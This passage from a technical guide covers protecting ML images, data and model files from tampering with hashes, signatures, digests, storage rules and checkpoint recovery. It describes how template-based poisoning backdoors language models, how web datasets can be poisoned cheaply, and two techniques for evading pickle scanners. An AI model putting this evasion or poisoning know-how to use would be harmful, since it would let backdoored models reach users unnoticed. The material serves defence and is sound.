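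AMD's exporter had a similar problem. It accepted connections on all network interfaces by default and did not check who was connecting. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0481* (2026) warns that outsiders could change a GPU's configuration and possibly make it unavailable, which is more serious than crashing a monitoring program. Operators can protect either exporter with a firewall rule that lets only their monitoring server connect.

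## Protecting images, data and model files from tampering

Isolation limits what a hostile program can reach, but an operator also needs to know whether a job's image, data and model file are the approved versions. The operator can check this with hashes and signatures if someone recorded them before the attacker gained access.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces a hash of 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a feasible way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given file. An operator who has the correct hash for a 16-gigabyte model can therefore detect any change to it by computing the file's hash and comparing the two.

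The operator has to get the right hash from somewhere safe. If it sits in the same bucket as the model, an intruder who replaces the model can replace the hash too. A digital signature solves this problem with a pair of keys. The publisher keeps a private key and gives everyone else the matching public key:

signature = Sign(private key, hash of the file)

Verify(public key, hash of the file, signature) = valid or invalid

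Azure checks a shared access signature (SAS) token with the same secret key that signed it. If model files are signed with a key pair instead, a serving pod needs only the public key to check them, so an intruder who takes over the pod cannot sign a forged model. The operator has to keep the public key where the intruder cannot replace it.

### Fetching images by digest

A container image's digest is its hash. Kubernetes' *Images* explains that, unlike a tag, a digest cannot be moved to a different image. A pod specification that identifies its image by digest therefore starts the same code every time.

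Attackers exploited movable tags twice in the spring of 2026. A malicious version of the Trivy scanner spread partly through Docker Hub. According to Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026), anyone who pulled it there under one of four tags, including `latest`, between 19 and 23 March may have had passwords and keys stolen.

On 22 April, an attacker used stolen Checkmarx credentials to overwrite five existing tags of KICS, the security company's tool for checking configuration files. One was `v2.1.20`, a version tag whose contents users would expect to stay the same. Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that the altered tool still worked but also sent its results, which often contain passwords, to the attacker. A build system that fetched KICS by its earlier digest would have kept running the genuine version.

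Docker noticed the change within about half an hour. Checkmarx had published no matching release, and the image's build record pointed to a code repository that was one day old. Docker advises users to switch to digests and to delete the malicious images from their machines, because pulling a clean copy does not remove a cached one. Docker also promotes its hardened images in the same post, but digests work with any image.

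Pinning an image by digest determines which code runs, but doesn't show whether that code is safe. Someone who copied the KICS digest an hour after the attack would have pinned the malicious version. A pinned image also gets no security updates until an engineer changes the digest.

Signatures let the cluster check who approved an image. An admission controller such as Kyverno can look for a signature on the image's digest and reject the pod if the signer is not on the operator's list. This would have stopped the altered KICS image only if the attacker could not also sign images with the stolen credentials. The signing key should therefore be separate from the registry password.

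### Signing a model as one unit

A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group that includes Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft, recommends one signature for the whole set. The publisher lists every file with its hash in a manifest and signs the manifest. A user checks the signature, recalculates the hashes and compares them with those in the manifest. Computers can hash the files in parallel, and a user who needs only some files can check only those.

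Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) turned this method into a standard for the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The signature goes in a separate file, so publishers can sign a model in any format without altering it.

Publishers can sign their files with a long-lived key or use Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a training job proves its identity to the service and receives a certificate that lasts only long enough to sign one model. Sigstore also records the signature in a log, where the publisher can look for models it did not mean to release.

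Signing only a model's weights leaves the other files in the release unprotected. Language models often come with templates, which arrange a user's message before the model receives it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through such files, which publishers often leave unsigned. The attacker changes how the model behaves, but the signature on the weights remains valid. Signing the entire release and checking the signature when the model runs prevents the attack, but this is rare on open model sites.

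Adoption of model signing is easier to confirm among publishers than among users. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) also reports that Google's Kaggle has integrated model signing, but describes the work there as an experiment and a prototype. Neither source reports how many users check the signatures.

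### Models that arrive after the check

A cluster that accepts only signed images may still load an unchecked model. In KServe, an open-source platform for serving models on Kubernetes, a helper program usually downloads the model from a bucket as the pod starts, after the admission controller has approved the pod. Kliukovkin (2026) points out in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that no admission check covers the downloaded bytes, so the pod serves whatever the bucket returns.

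One remedy is to package the model as a container image and attach it to the pod as a read-only volume, which Kubernetes has fully supported since version 1.36. The model's digest then appears in the pod's description, where an admission controller can check it. Kliukovkin, who wrote KServe's code for this method, tested it with a 140-gigabyte file. The first start on a node took about twice as long as loading the file from a storage bucket. Later starts took 11.7 seconds instead of 40.7 minutes, because the node had kept a copy.

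Alternatively, the helper program can check the model itself. Kliukovkin has proposed this to KServe's developers, who were still reviewing it in July 2026. Hashing a 140-gigabyte file during the download added less than 0.1% to the time. Reading the file again afterwards to hash it added 53%, or about 20 minutes.

Such a check can require one particular hash or accept any model with a valid signature. Requiring a hash admits only one version, and somebody has to update the hash for each release. A signature is more convenient, but an attacker who controls the bucket could swap in an older signed model with a known flaw. Kliukovkin's design therefore also compares the model's name and, where possible, its version.

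The check also has to fail when the signature is missing, because anyone who can replace the model can delete the signature beside it. An intruder can then stop new pods from starting by deleting signatures. Kliukovkin accepts that risk. This seems right for the insurer from the earlier example, because staff can write letters themselves for a day but may not notice false drafts.

### A signed manifest for a dataset

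The same method works for training data. Suppose the insurer has a dataset of three files, each containing a single digit that identifies the team handling one type of claim. The manifest lists each file with its SHA-256 hash. The table shows the first 12 characters of each hash.

| File | Content | Hash in the manifest |
|---|---|---|
| `water.txt` | 1 | `6b86b273ff34` |
| `fire.txt` | 2 | `d4735e3a265e` |
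| `theft.txt` | 3 | `4e07408562be` |

The insurer signs the manifest with a key that its training jobs cannot reach. An intruder then changes the digit in `theft.txt` from 3 to 0. The next training job checks the signature, which is valid, and recalculates the three hashes. For `theft.txt` it gets `5feceb66ffc8` instead of `4e07408562be`, so it stops before it trains on the file.

The intruder could try to get around the check in other ways:

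| Intruder's change | Result |
|---|---|
| Alters `theft.txt` and writes its new hash into the manifest | The hashes match, but the manifest's signature is invalid. |
| Deletes `fire.txt` | The check fails because a listed file is missing. |
| Adds `flood.txt` | The check fails only if the program also rejects files that are not on the list. |
| Restores last year's dataset with its signed manifest | The check passes unless the job requires a particular version. |

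*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends digital signatures for training data. The owner signs the original data, and anyone who changes it later signs the new revision. A signed, append-only record keeps the history of changes. The agencies advise operators to verify the database's certificate before each training run uses the data, and to abort the run and audit the whole database if the check fails.

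Some web datasets contain only links to pictures or pages, so anyone who buys an expired domain can change what the links to it return. According to the NSA guidance, controlling enough domains to poison one such dataset can cost as little as $60. The guidance recommends that the dataset's publisher list a hash for each item and that users discard any download whose hash does not match.

### What a valid signature misses

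A signature cannot reveal whether someone poisoned the data before it was signed. The NSA guidance describes how an attacker could edit Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled snapshot, which would preserve the edits even if volunteers soon reversed them. It cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

The guidance also suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues' 250-document result makes that advice less convincing. Owners get more protection from screening their data sources before they sign the data.

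An attacker who steals a signing key can sign any file, including a tampered one, and users will see a valid signature from the right publisher. Only an independent record could reveal the forgery. Sigstore's short-lived certificates reduce the risk from theft, and its log shows when each signing took place. However, an intruder who controls the training job can still request a certificate in the job's name, and the log helps only if the publisher checks it.

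Checking files on disk does not detect later changes. Another container with access to the same volume could alter the model after it is checked but before it is loaded. Kliukovkin notes that the helper program does not run again when only the serving container restarts, so the container may reload an altered file without a check. CoSAI recommends verifying the model both after the download and just before loading it. Even then, an intruder who controls the host can change the weights in memory, and GPU bit flips can change them too. Sharif points out that a model's signature does not cover its answers, and proposes an internet standard that would sign each answer separately.

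### File formats without code

A signature shows who approved a pickle file, but loading the file can still run code. Safetensors, a format Hugging Face released in 2022, removes that possibility. A Safetensors file has a header that gives the name, size and position of each array of numbers, followed by the numbers. The loading program copies the numbers into memory without running any code from the file. The format has passed independent security audits, according to *PickleBall*.

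The safetensors format does not prevent someone from changing the weights, so the file still needs a signature. Some models also come with separate Python code, which the loading software may run. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model* (2026) notes that Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, has a setting that controls whether this code runs. An operator who wants to load only data has to refuse the separate code as well as pickle files.

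People who need to load a pickle file can use a restricted loader, which permits only functions from an approved list. PyTorch, the most common library for training models, has used one by default since version 2.6. *PickleBall* examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4% contained a model that the restricted loader would reject. Some libraries turn the restricted loader off so that such models still work.

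*PickleBall* analyses each library's source code to produce a list of permitted functions for that library. In the researchers' tests, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. A company could use it for older models that are hard to convert, but about one in five harmless models might fail to load.

### What pickle scanners miss

Scanners inspect a file without loading it, and many search for the names of dangerous functions. Qin and colleagues describe two ways to evade them. An attacker can pack the pickle data in an archive that PyTorch can open but the scanner cannot. An attacker can also have the file change the table that links numbers to functions, then refer to a function by number instead of by name.

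Qin and colleagues tested three scanners, ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling, and none could read the specially packed files. PickleScan caught every file with an altered table, but ModelScan marked them all as safe and Fickling could not complete its scan.

PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, raised false alarms on 177 of 706 harmless models, or 25%. On Hugging Face's site, about a third of the pickle files with a scan result carried a "caution" label. Users who see that many warnings are likely to start ignoring them.

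Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond F1* how a good accuracy score can hide missing results. They ran three scanners on 135 types of test file they had built, 70 of them malicious.

| Scanner | Types it gave a verdict on | Malicious types it caught | Harmless types it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 67 of 135 | 22 of 70 | 0 of 65 |
| ModelAudit | 135 of 135 | 70 of 70 | 60 of 65 |
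| Fickling | 110 of 135 | 60 of 70 | 50 of 65 |

ModelScan gave no verdict on 48 of the malicious types, so a company that treated a missing verdict as a pass would have admitted them all. It was right every time it did give a verdict, so its score is perfect if missing verdicts are excluded. The false alarm rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Lan and colleagues deliberately gave many of the harmless files unusual structures.

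Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, also examines what a file does with each function. It found all 92 malicious models in their collection and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. Attackers have not yet had time to adapt to it. Scanners are therefore most useful for deciding which files to inspect more closely. The insurer could accept only Safetensors files for serving and convert any pickle model once, in an isolated container with no credentials or network connection. It should then delete the pickle copy so no program loads it by mistake.

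### Storage rules

Signatures reveal a replaced file, while storage rules can prevent the replacement or preserve the original. The insurer could use five rules for its letters and models:

| Rule | The insurer's setting | What an intruder could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identities for reading and writing | The training job reads letters and adds models to a test bucket. A release program copies approved models to the serving bucket, which the serving container can only read. | Take over the release program |
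| No public access | A setting for the whole cloud account overrides any bucket that an engineer makes public. | Use a stolen credential or signed link |
| Version history | The bucket keeps the old file when someone writes a new one under the same name. | Serve the new file, because programs receive the latest version by default |
| Write-once retention | Nobody can change or delete an approved version for a year. | Add a newer version beside it |
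| Access logs | The storage service records who read and wrote each file, and sends the log to another account. | Act under a legitimate identity |

Version history and write-once retention work best when the serving container is set to load a particular version or hash. Otherwise, an intruder can add a fake model as the newest version, and the container will load it even though the genuine one is still intact in the history.

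Following both rules also takes storage space. Hourly checkpoints of the insurer's 16-gigabyte model would fill about 11.5 terabytes in a 30-day run, not counting the extra data needed to resume training. Locking only one checkpoint a day would reduce that to 480 gigabytes, but a break-in could then destroy up to a day of training.

Retention also conflicts with requests to delete personal data. A customer may be entitled to have an old letter erased, and the NSA guidance says that even an append-only database may need deletions. The insurer could lock the manifest for years and the letters for a shorter period.

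Operators need to keep logs for longer than an intruder is likely to stay hidden. Azure's default retention period, for example, would have been too short to cover the time Microsoft's link was exposed.

### Finding the last trustworthy checkpoint

After a break-in, the operator first needs to establish when the intruder could have started changing files. That may be long before the first alarm, and the operator may not initially know the date, as happened at NHN Cloud.

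Suppose the 64-GPU training run from the Ray example sets off an alarm at the end of day 20. Storage logs show that a stranger first used the training job's credential on day 12. The company then works backwards:

1. It stops the run, revokes the credential and copies the logs to a clean account.
2. It selects the last checkpoint from before the first suspicious use, which is the one from the end of day 11.
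3. It compares that checkpoint with the signed manifest made at the time, using a copy of the public key from outside the affected cluster.
4. It checks the data, original weights and container image that the run had used up to then in the same way.
5. If any check fails, it tries an earlier checkpoint. If they all pass, it resumes on clean machines.

Going back to day 11 loses nine days of work, worth about $48,000 in rent. If the logs started only on day 12, the company could not rule out earlier use of the credential, and every checkpoint since the start of the run would be suspect. A signature made during the intrusion is weak evidence that a checkpoint is intact, because the intruder could have altered the weights before the training program signed them.

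The company also needs a record of how each checkpoint was made, including the data, settings and software version. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) warns that nobody can reconstruct this record afterwards. Training involves small random differences, so repeating a run produces slightly different weights and a different hash. This means the company cannot clear a suspect checkpoint by retraining it and comparing the files. It should keep the record outside the cluster so that an intruder in the cluster cannot rewrite it.

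### When to retrain

How much work the company has to repeat depends on what the intruder could change:

| What the intruder could change | Where to restart |
|---|---|
| Weights in the serving container's memory | Load the verified file on a clean machine |
| The stored model, after its owner signed it | Restore the signed version |
| The training program or its checkpoints | The last verified checkpoint from before the intrusion |
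| The training data | A checkpoint from before the run read the altered data, with the original data restored |
| The original weights | A verified copy from the publisher, followed by the whole fine-tuning run |

Only the last three rows involve retraining. Continuing to train a suspect checkpoint on clean data may weaken a backdoor only slowly, as in Souly and colleagues' experiment, and a company that does not know the trigger cannot measure whether the backdoor is gone.

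### Why tests alone cannot clear a model

Tests can find broad damage. If a model gave wrong answers to 0.1% of ordinary letters, it would have only about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 randomly chosen ones without an error:

(1 − 0.001)^3,000 ≈ 0.05

This calculation holds only if the test letters resemble the ones on which the model fails, but an ordinary letter would not contain a backdoor's trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possible triggers. Testing all of them at a million a day would take about 2,700 years, and the tester would also have to recognise the harmful answer. Standard tests did not reveal the backdoors in Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents.

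The NSA guidance suggests treating a sudden change in performance as a possible attack and a gradual one as a sign that the input data has changed. This can help an operator notice sabotage, but a backdoor that activates only on a trigger causes neither kind of change.

A company can reject a model because it failed a test, but it cannot rely on a pass to make up for missing records. If the company has no verified checkpoint from before the break-in, it should return to the publisher's original weights and data that it can still verify. The insurer would then have to fine-tune again on 40,000 letters, while a company that trained its model from scratch would have to repeat the entire training run.
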